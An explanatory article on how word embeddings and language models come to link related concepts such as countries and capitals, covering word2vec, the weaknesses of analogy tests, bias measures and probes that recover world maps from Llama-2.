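# How neural networks come to link related concepts, such as cities and countries, and why the links are only partly understood

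## What it means for a network to link two concepts

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its programmers choose the form of the calculations, and training on examples sets the numbers in them. The network represents each word or image as a vector, a list of numbers, and after training these vectors form recognisable patterns. The vector for Paris tends to lie near the vector for France, the vectors for the months of the year can form a circle, and the vector for a photograph of a country can lie close to the vector for the country's name. A link is any regular relation of this kind between two learned vectors. Nobody writes the links into the program, and researchers can measure them much better than they can explain them.

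### From a word or an image to a vector

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two models whose trained numbers anyone can download. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and use 2,880 numbers per vector, so each model's table holds about 579 million numbers. The larger model has 116.8 billion numbers in all.

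The vectors pass from the table through a series of layers, 36 of them in the larger model. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes them on. The multipliers in these sums are the network's weights. The layers of a language model also use information from earlier tokens, so a vector that started as the embedding of "Paris" can end up in different places after a sentence about France and a sentence about Texas. A representation is what the network computes for a word at a given layer, while the embedding is the word's starting point and is the same in every sentence. Much of the research uses smaller models than OpenAI's. For example, *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming directions inside language models, uses GPT-2 small (12 layers, 768 numbers per vector) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector).

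An image needs no lookup table, because it already consists of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. The network's layers transform these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2014 inspection of an image network in which early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. A late layer outputs a vector that serves as the network's representation of the whole image.

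### Training, and what "without explicit supervision" means

The weights start as random numbers, the embeddings among them, so at first Paris is no nearer to France than to any other word. Training changes this by measuring the network's error on a task and adjusting every weight to reduce it. For a language model the task is to predict the next token. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which concerns a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, gives the usual formula for the error:

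L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the sequence, and p is the probability the network gave the actual next token, given the tokens before it. If the text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the network gives "France" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.69.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described how to turn such an error into changes of the weights. A forward pass computes the output. A backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first, computing how much the error E would change if each weight w changed slightly. Each weight is then adjusted by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step that lowers the error, where ε sets the size of the step. The same rule changes the embeddings. Two words with similar continuations therefore receive similar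 corrections, which gives an intuition, though far from a derivation, for why their vectors might move closer together.

The network has a task with right answers, so the phrase "without explicit supervision" can mislead. The task is to predict the next token, and the text itself supplies the answer, which is why researchers call this self-supervised learning. The training data have no labels stating that Paris is in France, that both are places, or that their vectors should lie close together. The text may contain the sentence "Paris is in France", but the network receives it as a string of tokens to predict, like any other text.

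### Four words on a plane

Two numbers per word are enough to illustrate one way a network can link concepts. Let Paris be (2, 1), France (2, −1), Rome (−2, 1) and Italy (−2, −1). The first number separates the French pair from the Italian pair, and the second separates capitals from countries.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For Paris and France, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3 and each vector has length √5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. For Paris and Rome it is −0.6, and for Paris and Italy, which point in opposite directions, it is −1. Paris and France form a cluster because they lie closer to each other than to the rest.

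The offset from France to Paris is Paris − France = (0, 2), and the offset from Italy to Rome is the same. Adding this offset to Italy therefore gives Paris − France + Italy = (−2, 1), which is exactly Rome. Researchers have found approximate versions of this pattern for many real countries and capitals, and a later theory derives such coordinates from the statistics of text.

A link can also be a mapping, a single rule that converts one concept's vector into its partner's. In the example, reversing the sign of the second number converts each capital's vector into its country's. Clusters, shared offsets and mappings coincide here, which makes them easy to confuse, but they no longer coincide after small changes to the coordinates.

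| Paris | France | Rome | Italy | Cosine of Paris and France | Does Paris − France + Italy give Rome? | Does reversing the second number turn capitals into countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | −0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 0.6 | No, it gives (−2, 3) | Yes |

In the middle row, the offset works perfectly even though Paris is closer to Rome than to France. In the last row, each capital is next to its country, but the offset fails. Someone who reports that a network "relates Paris to France" may therefore have measured any of several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

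The mapping holds in every row, which is a reason for caution, because a matrix can fit many different arrangements of vectors. It computes each new number as a weighted sum of the old ones, and with two numbers per word, some matrix will map almost any two capitals to any two countries. A fitted mapping is evidence only if it also works for pairs that were not used to fit it.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton built a learning method on mappings. Each object gets a vector a, each relation gets a matrix R, and training moves R·a towards the vector of the correct partner. When they only minimised this distance, nearly everything shrank to zero, because identical vectors have no distance between them. So they also pushed R·a away from the wrong answers. In one test, the objects were the whole numbers from 1 to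 50 and the relations were additions and subtractions of up to 4. After training on 143 of the 430 true statements, the method completed all 430 correctly.

### Measuring links in many dimensions

People can't picture 2,880 dimensions, so researchers use summaries such as principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ranked by how much it varies along each. For the original four words, the first component is the French–Italian direction, with 80 per cent of the variation, and the second is the capital–country direction, with the remaining 20 per cent. A plot of the first two components often makes a cluster or a circle visible. But the ranking considers only variation, and a direction with little variation may still matter a great deal to what the network does.

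Researchers use a linear probe to look for a property they have chosen in advance. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , with weights fitted so that the sum matches the property. For the four words, a probe for "capital or country" needs weights of 0 and 1, which give 1 for the capitals and −1 for the countries. Researchers train the probe separately, after the network has been trained, and leave the network's own weights unchanged.

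When the property is a quantity such as latitude, R squared measures how well the predictions fit. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared prediction errors to the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. For three cities at latitudes 40, 50 and 60, predictions of 42, 50 and 58 give 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Predicting the mean, 50, for all three gives 0, and predicting 60, 50 and 40 gives −3, which is much worse than predicting the mean every time.

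A probe can also score well when the vectors don't contain the information it is meant to find. If each vector has 4,096 numbers and the researcher has only a thousand cities, a weighted sum can usually match their latitudes perfectly regardless, so the researcher needs to test the probe on cities that weren't used to fit it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further safeguards. Some researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights, from which it can often extract a surprising amount of information. The paper also describes a method from Hewitt and Liang, who fit the probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract its score on these from its score on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do better in this comparison than more complex probes, which can memorise the random labels.

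### Hinton's family trees

Links of this kind are much older than chatbots. A clear early case is the network in Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, which learned two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape and twelve people each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, connect the people, and the network had to answer questions of the form "Colin has-aunt whom?" There are 104 such questions with an answer in the trees, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. (Paccanaro and Hinton count 112 facts in the same trees, because each of the four children has two aunts and two uncles.)

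The input had 24 units, one per person, and 12 more, one per relationship. A unit is a single number in a layer. Each person's input vector had a 1 in that person's position and 0s everywhere else, so any two people had a cosine similarity of 0. Hinton chose this form to remove every clue about who resembled whom. The 24 person units fed into a group of 6 units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another group of 6. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and then 24 output units, one per person. The network had 576 connections between layers.

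After 1,500 passes through the training questions, Hinton looked at the weights that led from the 24 people to the first group of 6 units. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar representations. The training was supervised, since every question came with the right person as its answer, which is more help than a language model gets with family relationships. But neither the inputs nor the answers included nationality, generation or branch as features.

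Hinton explained why such features help in terms of what he called micro-inferences. If one unit stands for "old" and a relationship such as husband joins people of the same generation, a later unit can combine the two and favour old people as the answer. That unit can help answer many different questions. No person unit encoded sex, which fits this account because words such as "aunt" and "father" already fix the sex of the answer. Hinton suggested that a word like "spouse", which does not, would have pushed the network to encode the sex of the person in the question.

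He trained the network twice, from different random weights, and each time tested it on the four questions left out of training. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced this result, because the person in each test question had never appeared in training together with the correct answer. But eight answers are limited evidence, and Paccanaro and Hinton later reported that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from training. Their own method usually completed all 112 facts even when 28 of them were left out of training.

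### Three questions inside one

Asking why a network's links are not understood combines several questions, which are easier to separate in a network as small as Hinton's. One is which patterns are present in the vectors. Hinton could answer this by looking at the weights, and for larger networks researchers use cosine similarities, principal components and probes. Another is what in the data and the training produced those patterns. Hinton's remark about "spouse" is a hypothesis about this, and one could test it by adding the word, training again and checking whether a unit for sex appears.

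A network may contain a pattern without using it to compute its answer. Belinkov stresses that a successful probe cannot show whether the network uses the pattern, because the researcher fits the probe after the network has finished learning and without reference to the network's own task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which one property was random noise with no bearing on the task, and a probe could still read that property from the representations well above chance. To show that a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to intervene by changing the internal numbers and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

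For Paris and France, a cosine similarity of 0.6 between their vectors answers the question about structure. To study the link's origin, researchers could remove sentences from the training text and train the model again. To study its use, they could alter the vector for Paris and ask the model for the capital of France. Researchers often have good evidence on one of these questions and almost none on another, and people who say the links "are understood" or "are a mystery" are usually considering only one.

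### Why complete access is not an explanation

How a network works can be hard to understand even when, as with a downloadable model, every weight and intermediate result is open to inspection. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss this problem in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can list them and repeat the calculation, yet Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) makes the same point earlier, using artificial networks to examine what neuroscientists would gain from a complete record of a brain.

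Rotating the four word vectors from the example by the same angle changes all eight coordinates but preserves every cosine similarity and offset relation. If the next layer's weights were adjusted to match, the output would stay the same. A single number in the embedding table's entry for Paris therefore has no meaning by itself. The link lies in relations among many numbers, and finding it requires knowing which relations to look for.

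Lillicrap and Kording use compressibility to explain the gap between code and weights. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network that plays Go well reflects the game's complexity. Most of what a capable network contains comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particulars, such as the fact that children and clowns hold balloons. In their view, we lack an "intermediate language", a description compact enough to grasp and precise enough that a programmer could write a working network from it instead of training one.

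That argument dates from 2019 and needs some updating. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that the architecture, data, task and learning rule can all be inspected and that the obstacle is complexity. But they are more hopeful, and point to simplified networks whose learning can be fully described mathematically and to regularities that recur across systems. Their model is physics, which can describe a gas with a few quantities without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against that comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Simon and colleagues want laws for coarse averages, while Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description could perform the network's task. Research on the insides of trained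 models has also grown a great deal since 2019, though *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many striking results and little agreement on a framework.

Links between concepts are a promising place to look for short descriptions, because some links can be described very briefly. If the same offset leads from country to capital for a hundred countries, a single vector replaces a hundred separate entries. The network can still only learn from data that Paris belongs with France and Rome with Italy, because no rule predicts these pairings.

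## Countries and capitals in word vectors

Links between concepts became widely known in 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that each relation between words had its own characteristic vector offset. Two Google papers that year presented word2vec, a program that learns static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. With these vectors, Madrid − Spain + France gives a point closer to Paris than to any other word, though the program was never explicitly trained on what a capital is. Later tests confirmed the pattern but found it much weaker than the early scores suggested.

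### How word2vec trains

word2vec has two tables of vectors and no deep stack of layers. Every word has an entry in each table. The program uses a word's first entry, its word vector, when the word stands at the centre of a stretch of text. It uses the second entry, the context vector, when the word is a neighbour of the central word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions of the method. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

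An exact prediction would compare the central word with every word in the vocabulary, which can mean millions of comparisons at each step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with the easier task of telling real neighbours from random words. One training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes a word and a window of text around it, for example five words on either side. In "Paris is the capital of France", a window centred on "Paris" just reaches "France".
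2. It picks a true neighbour, France, multiplies the matching entries of Paris's word vector and France's context vector, and adds up the products. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns this sum into an estimated probability that the two words are real neighbours.
3. It draws a few random words as false neighbours, 2 to 5 for a large text collection and 5 to 20 for a small one, and computes the same probability for each.
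4. It adjusts all these vectors slightly, so that the probability rises for the true neighbour and falls for the false ones.

If v is the word vector of Paris, u the context vector of France and n₁, n₂ and so on the context vectors of the false neighbours, the adjustment increases

log σ(u · v) + Σ log σ(−nᵢ · v)

Suppose the vector v for Paris is (1, 0), the context vector u for France is (0, 2), and the only false neighbour is "teaspoon", with context vector (0, −2). Both sums of products are 0, so each pair gets a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the true pair adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × (0, 2) = (0, 0.1) to the vector for Paris. The false pair subtracts 0.1 × 0.5 × (0, −2), which adds another (0, 0.1), so the vector for Paris becomes (1, 0.2). The context vectors become (0.05, 2) for France and (−0.05, −2) for teaspoon. The probabilities are now 0.61 for France and 0.39 for teaspoon.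 Training repeats this step for every word in the text and its neighbours.

Words like "the" appear near almost every other word, so they are little help in telling words apart. The program therefore drops each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5 per cent of the text loses 98.6 per cent of its occurrences. The program also draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another is drawn only 8 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues had no derivation for either formula and kept them because they worked well in trials.

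The word vectors of Paris and France end up close because the two words appear near many of the same words, such as "French" and "Europe", so training adjusts their vectors in similar ways. No training step compares the two vectors with each other. It is harder to explain why the offset from France to Paris resembles the offset from Italy to Rome, and researchers have proposed several mathematical accounts of such analogies.

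### The plot and the test

Mikolov and colleagues trained 1,000-dimensional skip-gram word vectors and plotted the vectors for countries and their capitals along the first two principal components. The countries lie on one side of the plot and the capitals on the other, and the lines joining each country to its capital are roughly parallel.

A plot of a few dozen words can't show how general a pattern is, so "Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" also introduced a large test. It has 8,869 questions about meaning and facts (called semantic) and 10,675 about grammar, covering 14 relations. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. To answer "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", the program computes Greece − Athens + Oslo and finds the word whose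 vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the right answer is marked wrong. Because the vocabulary is large, a random guess almost never succeeds.

The score depended heavily on the method. With the same 320 million words of training text and 640 numbers per vector, skip-gram scored 55 per cent on the semantic questions, compared with 24 per cent for the version that averages neighbours and 9 per cent for an older recurrent network. The best skip-gram model, trained on 6 billion words, scored 66 per cent on the semantic questions and 65 per cent on the grammatical ones. Some other results in the paper were less regular. Applying the offset from Japan to sushi gave bratwurst for Germany, but tapas for France and pizza for the USA.

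These totals combine relations with very different scores. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) breaks the results down by relation for skip-gram vectors trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using a slightly modified scoring rule. The table shows six of the relations, with question counts for the full test from *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016).

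| Relation | Example | Questions | Correct, skip-gram vectors | Correct, count vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 506 | 91% | 99% |
| All capitals | Abuja, Nigeria | 4,524 | 78% | 93% |
| Male and female words | boy, girl | 506 | 76% | 60% |
| US city and state | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 | 57% | 65% |
| Adjective and adverb | amazing, amazingly | 992 | 24% | 14% |
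| Country and currency | Algeria, dinar | 866 | 15% | 11% |

Capitals are among the easiest relations in the test and also supply about a quarter of its questions, so they raise the total considerably.

The last column comes from vectors that no network learned. Levy and Goldberg gave each word one number for each combination of context word and position. The number was the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often the two co-occur than they would by chance, with negative values set to 0. Over the whole test, these vectors scored 68 per cent and skip-gram 67 per cent. They concluded that training preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts and doesn't discover new ones. Those scores depend on their modified rule. Under the original rule, skip-gram scored 63 per cent and the count-based vectors 45 per cent. Even so, 45 per cent without any neural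 network is strong evidence that much of the pattern comes from the text.

### Barring the question words

The standard scoring has a condition that is easy to overlook. If the question is "a is to a* as b is to what?", the program returns

the word x with the highest cos(x, a* − a + b), where x may not be a, a* or b

The scoring rules out the three question words, as a person solving the puzzle would. This rule would hardly matter if the offset led from b to the right word, which is the usual explanation of a correct answer. When Linzen removed the rule and reran the test with skip-gram vectors, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b itself in 93 per cent of the questions and a* in another 5 per cent. Greece − Athens + Oslo typically lies closest to Oslo, and Norway is chosen only after the scoring has excluded Oslo.

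If the result stays near b, choosing b's nearest neighbour should often give the right answer. Linzen tried this, ignoring the example pair, and got the right plural 70 per cent of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it should lead away from the answer, but it still gave the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the 14 relations, the standard method scored 0.60 and the nearest neighbour 0.24. Adding a* and b, without subtracting a, scored 0.31. So the offset contributes something, but the raw score greatly overstates how much.

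Linzen also reversed the test questions, which were to find a country from its capital. Finding the capital from the country uses the same offset in the opposite direction, so accuracy should stay the same if consistent offsets explained the score. It fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities and states. Across relations, these changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes for the nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't use the offset.

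Levy and Goldberg had already found an algebraic reason for this. When all vectors have length 1, the standard method is equivalent to finding the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The method therefore looks for a word that is similar to b and a* but not to a, and one large similarity can decide the result. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it returned Mosul. Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad than Iraq was (0.755 against 0.631), which outweighed Iraq's slightly greater similarity to England (0.153 against 0.130). When Levy and Goldberg scored candidates only by comparing the direction of their offset from b with that of the offset from a to a*, accuracy on the full test fell from 63 to 15 per cent.

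Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the check on a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. When they allowed the question words as answers, b was again the most common result. Accuracy also fell as the distance between the question words and the answer grew. They inferred that the offset is usually too small to move b to another word. They also point out that barring the question words can lower a score. For example, the right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which is barred.

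The inference about small offsets was probably wrong. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the offsets and found them about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding an offset to b gives a point far from b, but the move also leads away from every other word, so b is still the nearest word to that point.

### Classes of words and correct pairs

The analogy test's flaws leave open whether the vectors contain regular offsets, so Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly. They separated two properties that the test mixes together. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the offset from France to London. A shared direction therefore shows that the network distinguishes countries from capitals, but not that it matches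 France with Paris.

They measured the first property, offset concentration, as the average cosine similarity between the offsets in a relation. To measure the second, pairing consistency, they shuffled the pairs, matching France with London and China with Ottawa, for example, and compared the shuffled offsets with the true ones. The pairing score is the probability that two randomly chosen true offsets are more nearly parallel than two randomly chosen shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more regular than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means that they are always more regular. The table gives the results for word2vec vectors trained on Google News, averaged over the ten relations of each type in the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

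| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (bake, baker) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For facts about the world, most of the shared direction remains after shuffling. Pairing words from mismatched relations of this type gave a concentration of 0.260, higher than for the true pairs. The pairing score of 0.559 is only slightly above chance. It is an average over ten relations, including capitals, languages, animal sounds and the colours of things. Fournier and colleagues give no separate figure for capitals, which may well score higher. Inflections such as plurals do much better. Linzen's nearest-neighbour method did best on plurals,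 so a relation can have both close pairs and regular offsets.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the remaining parallelism as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than parallel but still more aligned than chance would produce. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) reports even lower average cosine similarities between offsets, from 0.05 to 0.11, for 19 sets of word vectors. A similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the nearly parallel lines in the 2013 plot misrepresent the full space. A plot of two principal components omits most of the differences between individual pairs.

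A weak common direction can still be useful. According to a formula from Fournier and colleagues, 50 offsets with an average similarity of 0.198 to one another have an average similarity of 0.46 to their mean direction, compared with 0.14 for 50 unrelated offsets. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each pair, which probably explains why Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points when they averaged ten example pairs instead of using one.

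### Relations that one offset cannot fit

Capitals score 91 per cent and currencies 15 per cent, a gap that is hard to reconcile with the idea that training encodes every relation as an offset. For some relations, an exact offset is impossible. If Oakland and Sacramento had exactly the same offset to California, they would have the same vector. The same problem arises for the countries that call their currency the dinar. Synonyms raise a different problem. If the offset from sofa to couch also led from couch to sofa, it would have to equal its own reverse, so it would have to be zero. Some of the differences in accuracy therefore come from the logic of the relation, whatever the training method.

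Other differences come from the training settings. Linzen compared vectors trained with windows of two and ten words on either side. The narrow window did better on verb forms such as "decrease" and "decreases" (0.70 against 0.44), while the wide one did better on American cities and states (0.68 against 0.42). The narrow window scored slightly lower overall (0.53 against 0.58), but it beat the nearest-neighbour method by a larger margin, so its vectors contained more evidence of consistent offsets.

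Kennedy and colleagues describe a method that finds capitals without offsets. It rephrases "What is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" as "Which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?" It trains a simple classifier to recognise capitals and multiplies the classifier's score by the candidate's cosine similarity to France. On the Google News vectors, it scored 0.54 on a measure that combines the number of correct answers found with their rank, compared with 0.35 for the average offset. Their own method, which moves from the source word along the direction that best separates the source words from the target words, scored 0.58. All three methods could return the question words. Much of what looks like a rule for finding capitals may therefore come from two simpler links, a shared region for capitals and the closeness of each capital to its own country. These links would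 still need an explanation, and experiments that remove sentences about countries and capitals from the training text offer evidence about their origin.

### Unwanted associations

The process that places Paris near France has no way to select which regularities of the text to absorb. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested for associations that psychologists had found in people. They used GloVe vectors, static word embeddings fitted to co-occurrence counts from a very large collection of web pages. Their test takes two groups of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's first names, and two groups of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. For each target word w, they compute

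s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size is then

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

A d of 0 means that both groups of names have the same average association. With groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the words in X share one value of s and all the words in Y share another. To check whether a result could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues regrouped the target words at random and counted how often the difference was as large.

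Words for flowers were closer than words for insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size was 1.81 for the association of men's names with career words and women's names with family words. Both values are large, but they measure how consistently the groups differ, not how far apart the vectors are. Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors for 50 occupations with American employment figures. They found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's association with female words and its share of women workers. The vectors reflected accurate information about employment as well as stereotypes, and nothing in the training separates the two.

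This test measures closeness rather than using the analogy method, which can produce misleading evidence of bias. In "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the standard scoring bars "doctor" as an answer, so the method has to give a different word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot made this objection in their 2020 paper *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor*.

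### Offsets in language models

Offsets for facts are less regular in the embedding tables of language models than word2vec's success might suggest. Fournier and colleagues obtained pairing scores for facts about the world of 0.569 for the language model BERT (2018) and 0.513 for GPT-2 (2019), against 0.623 for GloVe. The BERT and GPT-2 scores don't cover the models' later layers.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied those later layers in Llama-2-7b, a language model that Meta released in 2023. When they applied the arithmetic to the raw representations, as in Athens − Greece + China, the nearest neighbour was correct in 47 per cent of cases. They then transformed the representations using weights from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. With heads that copy the meanings of words, accuracy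 rose to 80 per cent. In this model, the offsets are more regular in some directions of the space than in the whole space, though only an intervention could show whether the model uses them to answer questions.

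## Reading a world map out of a language model

A map is a larger structure than the offset between a country and its capital, because thousands of places have to be in the right arrangement at once. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered such a map from the vectors inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They took this as evidence that such models learn more than an "enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word embeddings instead of a language model and got a blurred version of the same map. Much of Llama-2's remaining advantage was in assigning places to the right country. The dispute is about how much one can infer from a successful probe, and it builds on older attempts to find maps in text.

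### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether newspapers contain enough information to locate 50 large American cities. They took samples of 3 to 5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They used latent semantic analysis to compress the table of counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

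One axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude, at 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal* and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the other two papers. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on an almost blank sheet, the average positions they marked correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.83. The text method also doesn't determine which direction is north or which is east, because a mirror image of the plane fits the similarities equally well.

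News stories often open with the names of a city and its state, which might have produced the pattern. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) extends the approach to Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*.

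Part of the weakness came from the method. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by adjusting the settings, for example by leaving out very short documents. They then estimated the position of each of the 50 cities from the true locations of 1,283 other American towns. For each city, they took the towns with the highest pointwise mutual information with it, discarded outliers and averaged the remaining positions. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they averaged, although this version also used far more text. The use of known locations matters for the later dispute because researchers also fit probes to the true coordinates of thousands of places.

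Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, brought probes and language models to the question. They put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the vectors from the last four layers of three kinds of model, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude on 80 per cent of the cities and tested them on the rest. As a control, they fitted the same probes to shuffled coordinates. Their score is

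1 − (error with the true coordinates / error with shuffled coordinates)

so 0 means that the probe did no better than with shuffled coordinates. Linear probes scored 0.36 for GPT-2, 0.50 for word2vec and 0.56 for the larger version of BERT. When the probe was a small non-linear network, word2vec had the highest score of all, 0.67. The average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres were small enough to suggest the right continent, but little more.

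Liétard and colleagues concluded in 2021 that language models encode limited geographic information. They also found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, so the models may have been too small. Gurnee and Tegmark's main objection to the study was the size of its models. The largest had 345 million weights, and the largest Llama-2 model has about 200 times as many.

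### A probe for 39,585 places

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of names with known positions in space or time. The world list, which includes cities, lakes and buildings, comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. To avoid obscure places, they kept only those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. They ran each name through the model and saved the vector at its last token in every layer. That vector can contain information from all the earlier tokens, so at the end of "St. Peter's Basilica" it can reflect the whole name.

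They then fitted a probe by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A has one row for each place and one column for each number in the place's vector, or 4,096 columns for the smallest Llama-2 model. Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit quirks of the training places. Suppose each vector has only one number, and two places have the values 1 and −1 and latitudes 10 degrees above and below the average, respectively. Without the penalty, the best weight is 10. With λ = 2, it shrinks to 5. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ using only the training places and measured R squared on places they had not used to fit the probe.

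The table gives their results at 60 per cent of each model's depth, for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

| List | Names | R squared, 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
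| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

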